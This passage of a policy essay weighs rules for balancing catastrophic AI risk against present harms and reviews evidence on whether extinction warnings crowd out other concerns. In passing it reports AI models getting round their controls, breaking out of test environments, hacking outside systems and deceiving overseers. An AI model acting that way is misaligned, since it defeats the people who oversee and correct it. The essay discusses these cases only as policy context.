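If the director decides that no outcome counts for more than 100 million deaths, the one-in-a-billion threat has an expected harm of a tenth of a death. Without a cap, the expected harm would be eight deaths if she counted only people now alive, and ten million if she counted Bostrom's 10^16 future people. The cap therefore mainly protects her from arguments about the far future, since she would not have spent most of her budget to prevent eight expected deaths anyway.

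The cap handles the two licence applications well, because a slightly higher probability adds only slightly more expected harm. It also gives the right answer on the drug ban as long as both viruses would kill the same number of people. But it can give a badly wrong answer when a precaution risks a larger disaster than the one it prevents. For example, a precaution might remove a 1 per cent chance that 100 million people die but create a 0.9 per cent chance that everyone dies. With the cap, the precaution appears to reduce expected deaths from 1 million to 900,000. Without the cap, it raises them to 72 million. The director could avoid this by giving each additional death less weight, but never zero, though she would still be treating the eight-billionth death as less important than the first.

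A cap does little to resolve disagreement over probability. If a smaller risk of 1,000 expected deaths competes for the money in the budget model, a disaster at the cap gets about 96 units using the researcher's odds and 38 using the doctor's. That is still a smaller disagreement than the one over the threshold, where the choice was between 92 units and nothing.

Reserved shares remove the need to settle the odds. The philosopher Harry Lloyd has defended a version for a single person torn between moral theories, in which she divides her resources in proportion to her confidence in each theory and treats each theory as if it owned its share and could trade with the others. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described a looser practice called "worldview diversification", which meant putting substantial resources behind every outlook it found highly plausible. The director's task is easier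 in one way, because the outlooks she must balance belong to people who can negotiate for themselves.

The researcher can spend his share of the money on the one-in-a-billion threat without reducing the lawyer's share. This arrangement doesn't require a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, but someone has to decide who counts as having a separate outlook. If the researcher has a colleague who worries about engineered viruses rather than runaway machines, each of them may ask for a share.

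Fixed shares can also be wasteful. In the model's standard case, with 100,000 expected deaths against 1,000, giving catastrophe a third of the budget leaves about 3,570 expected deaths, compared with 135 under the best split. Trading would recover some of this loss if the lawyer had something to gain from it. It might not help with things everyone wants, such as a shared database of accidents, because each group would prefer another group to pay for them.

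The drug ban reveals a more serious problem. A few officials could draft a ban in a week, so the researcher could impose enormous losses on the doctor's patients while using a tiny share of the budget. Reserved shares work for inspectors and research grants, but not for prohibitions, unless the director charges each group for the losses its rules impose on others. To do that, she would again have to estimate those losses.

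### Precaution for catastrophes alone

Precautionary principles came into environmental law because regulators had waited too long for proof, as they did with asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the stronger Wingspread statement of 1998, people should take precautions, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

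Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong versions of the principle as "literally paralyzing". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A strict reading therefore rules out both imposing the drug ban and not imposing it.

Confining the precautionary principle to catastrophes makes it less sweeping. Sunstein himself proposed one such version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to develop another in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Gardiner imagines choosing between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, when nobody knows the odds. He would take the second, following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case.

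Gardiner thinks this is reasonable only under four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

An article in Lawfare treats AI as a prime candidate for maximin regulation. AI clearly meets the third condition and may meet the first. A range from one in a million to one in ten is so wide that the director hardly has a probability to work with, even though the researcher and the doctor could each insist that their own estimate is decent. The maximin rule doesn't apply to Marta and Daniel's argument, because they agreed that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100.

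Of the conditions, AI fails the one about gains. The doctor, for example, cares a great deal about the medicines her patients would lose. Sunstein makes the same complaint about the principle in general. He agrees that people should remove a catastrophic risk if doing so costs almost nothing, but disputed precautions are usually expensive. He imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can remove each one at a high price. It might spend everything on removing one and have nothing left for a terrible hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening. A single catastrophic risk can therefore dominate the agenda even if nobody makes an arithmetical mistake.

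Sunstein would replace Gardiner's condition by having regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He would still take strong measures against a real catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting would be imprudent, and he accepts that some may turn out to be excessive. He also notes that two standard examples in this literature, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. That is a reason to be less confident about adding AI to the list. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner found a core, arguing that several different practices match people's intuitions better than one principle does.

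The condition that outcomes be realistic is supposed to deal with the one-in-a-billion threat. If the figure is reliable, the first condition fails and the rule doesn't apply. If somebody made it up, the director has to judge whether the threat is credible, and her two licence applicants will argue about what counts as credible instead of about numbers. The rule fails completely in the case of the drug ban. A pandemic is possible with or without the ban, so the worst cases are equally bad and maximin can't choose between the options. If the ban had completely removed the engineered virus, and that virus would have killed slightly more people than the natural one, maximin would have favoured the ban however likely it made a natural pandemic.

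| Rule | One-in-a-billion threat | Just above or below the line | Harmful drug ban | One in ten or one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Outranks every lesser harm | Sharp line for size, none for probability | Director refuses it if she counts every pandemic | Same priority either way |
| Threshold, then free choice | May go ahead | Opposite decisions | Director may miss the harm if she counts only what AI causes | Result depends on whose estimate she uses |
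| Cap | Counts for almost nothing | Small difference | Director refuses it, if both viruses are equally deadly | Smaller gap, but still a large one |
| Reserved shares | Researcher may spend his own share on it | No line | Shares don't restrain bans | Nobody has to settle it |
| Precaution for catastrophes alone | Depends on whether it is realistic | Line between realistic and unrealistic | Tie, or the wrong answer | A wide range is a reason to apply the rule |

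### Measures with several uses

The director can postpone some of these choices by starting with measures that several of her visitors want. Studies of precaution call a policy "dual purpose" if it does some good even when it fails at its main task. One example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a measure against climate change that also helps with a local environmental problem. Arnold and Toner (2024) argue in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" is holding AI governance back and that both sides should pursue the policies they share.

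In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) proposes requiring safeguards for any AI used where safety or rights are at stake, setting up a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, funding independent bodies to audit models and check developers' claims, and paying for open tools that smaller firms and regulators could use for oversight. She writes that people can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits even if they never agree about the chance of extinction.

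An incident database would let the researcher learn of a model that got round its controls before the same fault did any damage. The lawyer could also use it to discover that one program had refused hundreds of families for the same bad reason, but only if the reporting form had a place for refusals. A form designed by the researcher alone probably wouldn't have one.

Audits also overlap only in part. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities and one looking for discrimination both need access to the model and the firm's records, and the right to publish. But the first team tries to make the model break into a network, while the second sends it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. The director saves money on access and negotiation but still needs both teams.

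Resilience, meaning the ability to keep working through a shock and recover from it, probably has the widest appeal. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an escaped AI model, a criminal gang or a flooded basement. The doctor would support paying for that even if the odds of an AI disaster were one in a million or zero. Resilience does much less about the researcher's worst fear, because backup systems don't help if everyone is dead, and it does nothing for a family that can't find a flat.

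The researcher's main objection is that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always grown step by step, and that early aircraft inspections developed into modern airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This reply is persuasive for any disaster that leaves people able to investigate it, as plane crashes do. It is much weaker for extinction, because people could learn only from near misses.

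### Where the overlap ends

A six-month pause in training new models would please the researcher and perhaps the union official, who wants more time to negotiate before the next wave of automation. The lawyer would gain little, because the screening program already in use would go on rejecting her clients. The doctor would have to wait six months longer for newer models.

Published weights divide people differently. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small models can run on a user's own machine, which is cheaper, protects privacy and may make them easier to audit. A hospital could use one without sending out its patients' records. But more people could also misuse these models, and a regulator has fewer ways to stop them. Letting approved auditors examine a model in private would satisfy the lawyer if she only wanted evidence, but not a small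 hospital that wanted to run the model.

Surveillance could become the hardest of these disputes. While only a few companies with large data centres can train dangerous models, a regulator needs to watch only those companies. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that holds, training a model with abilities that once needed a data centre will eventually cost about as much as a family car. Monitoring everyone who could afford that would take a far more intrusive government, and Kembery warns that over-regulation could concentrate power and damage liberal democratic values. Someone who regards permanent authoritarian rule as the catastrophe to avoid would see such surveillance as a way of bringing it about.

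The need for secrecy limits even incident reporting. A detailed account of how a model helped design a toxin would help poisoners as well as other laboratories, so the researcher would share it with only a few officials. The lawyer has spent years asking companies to disclose how their programs make decisions, and she'd be right to suspect that some would call embarrassing findings dangerous to avoid publishing them. The director could publish findings about discrimination in full, keep instructions for weapons private, and have an independent official decide the cases in between.

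### What the researcher would have to give up

A pluralist has to reject absolute priority, because under it every view except the researcher's would count only in a tie. The other rules leave room for several views, but they differ in how much the researcher must concede.

Under a threshold, he has to stop reducing the danger once it falls below the line, even if he could reduce it further. This may give him less than ranking by expected harm would. In the standard case, that ranking gives catastrophe 73 units, while a line at 1 in 100,000 guarantees only 46. A cap weakens his argument only a little if he cares about people now alive, but removes most of it if it rests on 10^16 descendants. Precaution only for catastrophes is the least useful to him, because the doctor can block it by showing that his proposal would cost a great deal. With reserved shares, he has to leave money with people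 who, by his estimate, are spending it on much smaller problems.

A threshold limits what firms may do, and reserved shares limit how the director spends her own budget, so she can use both. She might refuse licences above a risk threshold, apply the same threshold to the side effects of her own orders, set aside 80 units for catastrophe and guarantee the other 20 to the remaining outlooks. Suppose the disaster would kill 100 million people. On the researcher's odds, her split leaves about 3,500 expected deaths, while the best split on those odds leaves 1,350. On the doctor's odds, her split leaves about 135, while the best leaves 4. Both the researcher and the doctor would tell the director that her compromise leads to avoidable deaths, but they would want her to move the money in opposite directions.

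## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to other harms

When the housing lawyer hears that 80 of the director's 100 units will go to catastrophe, she says she has been losing out to it for years. She thinks each headline about the end of the world makes people care a little less about a family that can't rent a flat. Others have made the same complaint. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that Price singled out for criticism. The House of Lords thought fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*

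The distraction claim can mean at least four things:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about the harm AI already does.
- News about extinction takes the place of news about other harms.
- Research on catastrophe draws people and money away from research on other harms.
- Governments that act on catastrophe do less about everything else.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and none of them depends on anyone's motives. Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from plagiarism and water use. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Most of the warnings are probably sincere, but sincere warnings can reduce news coverage of other harms as easily as cynical ones can.

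A falling share of attention isn't enough to prove displacement either. Suppose the director has £10 million and spends £3 million on the lawyer's concerns. A scare about extinction persuades parliament to double the director's budget, and she now spends £4 million on the lawyer's concerns and £16 million on catastrophe. The lawyer's share has fallen from 30 per cent to 20, but spending on her concerns has risen by £1 million. To prove displacement, the lawyer would have to show that her concerns would have received more than £4 million without the scare. Parliament may also have taken the extra money from road repairs, in which case catastrophe displaced spending on roads rather than on another AI harm.

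### Five headlines and eighteen messages

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

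Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. These were the effects of reading about existential risk:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
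| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upwards because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

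People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. In Study 1, they also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if reading about extinction distracted them from those harms. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

Study 2 gives some sign of displacement. People's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points, though the P-value missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance by 0.001. Study 3 was larger and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as big as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is probably too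 small to move inspectors away from immediate harms.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which they can't establish. Participants already knew whatever years of news had taught them about bias and lost jobs. If newspapers replaced those stories with stories about extinction, readers might gradually stop hearing about present harms at all, and an experiment with five headlines couldn't detect that. Rating scales also let people report more worry about every risk, while a legislature with limited time has to choose which risks to address.

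Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four and had to choose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, so people may respond poorly to the abstract idea of extinction rather than to the thought of mass death.

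Trippenbach and colleagues believe the existential danger is real and want the public to demand action on AI, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about this danger would fail. But each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health. The method also only ranks messages against one another, and a message that comes last may still persuade some people.

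### What newspapers printed before the autumn of 2026

Existential risks made up a small share of the AI harms covered in English-language news between January 2022 and October 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected articles from 27 countries over that period and used a language model to summarise every negative effect of AI in each one, which produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles. In North America, societal risks accounted for 50.9 per cent of the effects and existential risks for 6.7 per cent. The existential share in Europe was 9.0 per cent. Even if every existential risk in the North American articles had taken the place of some other harm, the other harms would have lost less than 7 per cent of their mentions.

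That is a useful upper limit, but it applies only to mentions, so a front-page interview with a worried Nobel laureate counts the same as a sentence near the end of a business story. Paywalls and dead links also kept about three-quarters of the articles out of the sample.

A newspaper's politics may affect how its readers see AI more than the argument about extinction does. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared American outlets and found that those on the right wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while those on the left wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. So coverage of the union official's cause may vary between newspapers regardless of what the researcher does.

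### A resignation with 125 million views

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him.

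Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier warnings that reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's post spread further mainly because the audience had changed. By September, 77 per cent of Americans in one poll were worried about rising electricity rates, and at least 71 per cent in two others opposed a data centre in their area. If he is right, anger about a present harm helped the warning about extinction to spread.

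Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", in which a belief becomes more plausible to people simply because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false warnings, so the number of views isn't evidence either way about whether Coxon is right.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing, Axios reported. Lichtenberg takes reactions like these as a sign that politicians can now discuss extinction without embarrassment. Some supporters of regulation therefore see the episode as an opportunity to get it.

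Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wants governments to encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he fears that a panic about extinction will keep people from discussing this. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he had many other worries about things already on their way. Most of the interview is about jobs, and he gives no evidence that people have stopped discussing them.

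Arvind Narayanan, one of the three who answered the extinction statement in 2023, and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific complaint in an October 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that swarms of AI agents hacked outside systems over the summer, and that this received orders of magnitude less news coverage than Coxon later did. They think this shows that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded dangers. Such cyberattacks could also become catastrophic, so the director would have to ask which catastrophic risk the news coverage was about.

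The comparison is good evidence about what catches people's attention, but weaker evidence of displacement. The hacks came to light before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have reduced their initial coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the coverage was thin because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have led some new readers to learn about the hacks, since Mint's article about Coxon also describes models breaking out of their test environments.

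They are more convincing when they distinguish between worrying about AI and considering it one of the most important problems. Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but only about 0.5% of Americans tell Gallup that AI, or the advance of technology generally, is the country's most important problem. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in five countries in June 2025. A senator can therefore safely call AI frightening while working on other issues.

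So far there is more evidence of alarming statements than of new rules. When Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators inside the companies and slower development, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump immediately rejected the idea. GZERO Media's columnist saw little hope of regulation and advised people worried about extinction to warn about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. A ban on superintelligence also wouldn't change the program that rejects the lawyer's clients. Campaigners against data centres may gain the most, because politicians were already using the researchers' warnings to call for pauses, according to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*.

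Warnings about catastrophe could also hurt other causes by discrediting them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts in his newsletter, Interconnects, that people who want faster progress will cite the "mass delusion" over extinction as a reason to dismiss all safety work. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to discuss but takes attacks on infrastructure seriously, and he finds that position increasingly hard to hold in public. Such a backlash could harm work on other risks even if that work still received plenty of attention.

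### Separate research fields

The bibliometric evidence is good at showing that researchers on catastrophe and on present harms work apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who placed 95.4 per cent of papers under disengagement, combined their two scores for each paper into four modes:

| | Treats the concerns separately | Joins them together |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly discusses the other field's positions | Disengagement (3,373 papers) | Compartmentalized coexistence (72) |
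| Discusses them directly | Radical confrontation (32) | Critical bridging (59) |

Radical confrontation, which means trying to discredit the other field, was more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers, at 1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent. Some of those ethics papers themselves claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from other harms. One would expect this difference if ethics researchers felt that safety research was displacing their work, but their complaints aren't evidence that it is.

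The language model's scores are somewhat unreliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared them with their own, agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for joining concerns, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when they found the explanations convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check on the model, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen its explanations by then.

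Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify the papers as safety or ethics research and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7 per cent. But by the same keywords, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects to some extent, so the border between the fields is less clear than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

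Neither study shows that one field took anything from the other. The two fields may not compete for the same researchers, since a mathematician who studies how models deceive their overseers might never have worked on housing discrimination. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety, so ethics was at least as well represented at these conferences. But a foundation might well have cut its grants for fairness research to pay for safety research, and neither count of papers would reveal it until years later, if at all. To detect displacement, somebody would have to follow the same funders and doctoral students over time and find out what they would otherwise have chosen.

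Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields also work on some of the same problems, including models that nobody can explain, tests that don't measure what they should, and weak governance. A grant for any of these could help both the researcher and the lawyer. But technical work on making models robust appeared in a fifth of the disengaged papers and in none of the 59 that tried to join the fields.

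### Laws, institutes and money

Governments offer the most direct test of displacement, because each has limited staff and money. One way to test for it is to count the risks that laws cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents, each scored from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers each of 24 risks. An analyst could use these scores to check whether documents about discrimination became rarer as documents about catastrophe became more common.

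The count would be biased against the lawyer's concerns, however, because the collection usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A law against housing discrimination can protect her clients without mentioning software. Nobody wrote general laws about machines that escape human control, so rules on that danger almost always mention AI and enter the count. A gap in the scores might therefore mean that legislators neglected discrimination, or that they dealt with it decades earlier. The scores also measure how extensively a document covers a risk, not how many inspectors enforce its rules.

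In 2025, California's legislature worked on SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, in the same session as SB 243 and AB 1064, two bills about children and chatbots. According to an account quoted in *AI #138 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, the trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each registered nearly $200,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year on the two chatbot bills and many others. TechNet spent about $10,000 more on advertisements against AB 1064. One session is weak evidence, but the visible opposition to the chatbot bills came from industry rather than from people worried about extinction.

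What happened in Britain looks more like displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The lawyer could fairly say that a public body had put severe harms first and left out the harms that concern her. But fear of extinction is hard to blame for the change, because the new name replaced "safety", the word that people worried about runaway AI prefer, with "security", which suits a ministry concerned with crime and foreign enemies. Whether her clients lost anything also depends on whether another regulator took up the work.

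The institute has since acquired a quite different task. Britain's AI minister said it would help direct the country's $675 million fund for investing in AI, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. If that takes much of its staff's time, the researcher and the lawyer will both have lost some of it to industrial policy. (The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI faced their own dispute over which risks to make compulsory.)

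The director could test the claim in her own office by recording where each new team's staff came from. If parliament paid for ten new people to examine dangerous models, the lawyer has lost nothing so far. If the ten came from the team that examined screening programs, the director should be able to count the complaints about those programs that now go unanswered.

### The complaint in reverse

The researcher could argue that daily stories about bias, deepfakes and lost jobs leave no attention for dangers nobody has seen yet. He has some good evidence. In the articles Allaham and colleagues collected from North America, the share for societal risks was more than seven times the share for existential risks. In the message test, messages about jobs and children did much better than messages about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most claims about extinction, also agree that governments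 spend far too little on catastrophes in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended ways to prepare, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments paid for only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments fail to prepare mainly because voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparation.

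The researcher has to meet the same standard of proof as the lawyer, and he doesn't meet it either. A small share of the news doesn't show that other stories took his place. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, which could have tested whether such stories make people worry less about extinction, but their article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines. Governments also neglect many present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots that send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which could weaken journalism so slowly that people get used to it. (Kasirzadeh would call this an accumulative risk.)

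Attention to present harms may sometimes help the researcher's cause. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the first summits, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. They want campaigners to build on worries about jobs and children until the public demands rules that would also make catastrophe less likely. That could work, but legislators might instead pass a law on children's chatbots and decide they had dealt with AI, which would be a real case of a present harm crowding out the researcher's concern.

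The 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. Few governments would have had to close clinics to pay for this, so the needs of existing patients are a poor explanation for why they didn't.

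## Combining different attitudes to risk

Voters who won't pay a dollar or two a year to prepare for a pandemic may think one is unlikely, or they may accept the forecast but count the worst case less heavily than a more cautious person would. Marta and Daniel agreed on every probability but disagreed about publishing the model's weights because they differed in how heavily they counted the worst case. If we assume for now that everyone agrees on the probabilities, the director still has to make one decision for people with different attitudes to risk.

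### Putting a number on caution

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory allows for some caution. A man who has only £1,000 may refuse to bet it all on a coin toss, because losing it would hurt him more than doubling it would help. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives an example that is harder to explain this way. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory she should gamble, since the second reserve offers 50 species on average, but it seems quite rational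 to choose the certain 49.

The philosopher Lara Buchak made room for people like Sheila with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and let pₖ be the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as uₖ. The gamble is then worth:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Sheila starts with the worst outcome, since she is certain to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of her probability of reaching it. This risk function has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a risk-avoidant person, r(p) is less than p between 0 and 1, as with r(p) = p². With that function, she values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, compared with an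 expected utility of 5.

This kind of caution gives small chances of loss more weight than their probability, and small chances of gain less. With r(p) = p², a 1 per cent chance of losing a million lives counts as a loss of 19,900 lives, about twice the expected figure of 10,000. But a 1 per cent chance of saving a million lives counts as a gain of only 100. The doctor should notice this before she agrees that regulators ought to be risk-avoidant, because many of the cures she hopes for are unlikely but would bring large gains.

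The formula also fits Daniel. Publishing saves 40 lives if nothing goes wrong and loses a net 1,960 if the attack happens, which has a 1 in 100 chance. Marta uses r(p) = p, so for her publishing is worth −1,960 + 0.99 × 2,000 = 20 lives. Daniel multiplies the attack's expected harm by five, which is equivalent to setting r(0.99) at 0.95, so for him publishing is worth −60 lives. Someone with r(p) = p² would get 0.2, just enough to favor publishing.

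### Choosing for people whose attitudes nobody knows

Marta and Daniel have consulted their own attitudes to risk, but neither is likely to be a patient in a hospital under attack. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that when we choose on someone else's behalf, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as the most risk-avoidant reasonable person would. She later applied the same idea to future people, whose attitudes nobody can know, and concluded that climate policy should be about as cautious as precautionary principles usually require.

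The word "reasonable" excludes extreme attitudes to risk. Buchak suggests that someone may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. This sets r(0.5) at one-sixth, so an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth about 1.7. If the rest of the curve is a simple power of p, the power is about 2.6, and publishing the model is worth about −11 lives. A director who knew nothing about the patients would therefore side with Daniel, though Daniel is more cautious than she needs to be.

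Buchak defends the default by contrasting it with buying ice cream for an acquaintance. If most people like chocolate, that is a good enough reason to buy him chocolate, even though a sizeable minority prefers vanilla. But if most people would accept a certain risk and a sizeable minority would refuse it, she thinks the majority's willingness isn't a good enough reason to impose the risk on him.

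Pettigrew agrees with Buchak about sizeable minorities. His example is a roped party of eight climbers, five of whom would go on to the summit while three would turn back. The leader can't consult them, and if she falls, they all fall. He thinks she should turn back. But under Buchak's principle, she would also have to turn back if there were a one-in-a-million chance that a single companion was that cautious, and Pettigrew finds this much too strong. He points out that somebody can reasonably be cautious enough to oppose all nuclear power, yet a government may still build the plants.

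He would instead average the risk functions of the people affected, giving more weight to the cautious ones. He would do this only where someone might be harmed, so a man may take his nervous friend to a city that will be either good or wonderful. Others have proposed an unweighted average. The director could estimate one by surveying people, which makes it more practical than a default designed for cases where people's attitudes to risk are unknown.

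Even a plain average gives cautious people a lot of power in this case. If half the public are like Marta and half like Daniel, the average of 0.99 and 0.95 is 0.97, and publishing is worth −20 lives. The laboratory could publish only if fewer than a quarter of the public were like Daniel. This doesn't make the average unfair, since Daniel objects to publishing more strongly than Marta favours it. But a director who called it a neutral compromise would mislead Marta.

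### Everyone prefers the option that turns out worse

Suppose the director can approve one of two diagnostic tools for two towns of equal size. The modest tool will save two lives in each town. The stronger one works with only one make of scanner, so it will save five lives in one town and none in the other, and each town is equally likely to have the right make. The residents of both towns are risk-avoidant, and each town prefers, for its own people, saving two lives for certain to an even chance of saving five. But the stronger tool is certain to save five lives in total, one more than the modest tool. Pettigrew uses a case with the same numbers, about two people called Asa and Bea, in his blog post *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023).

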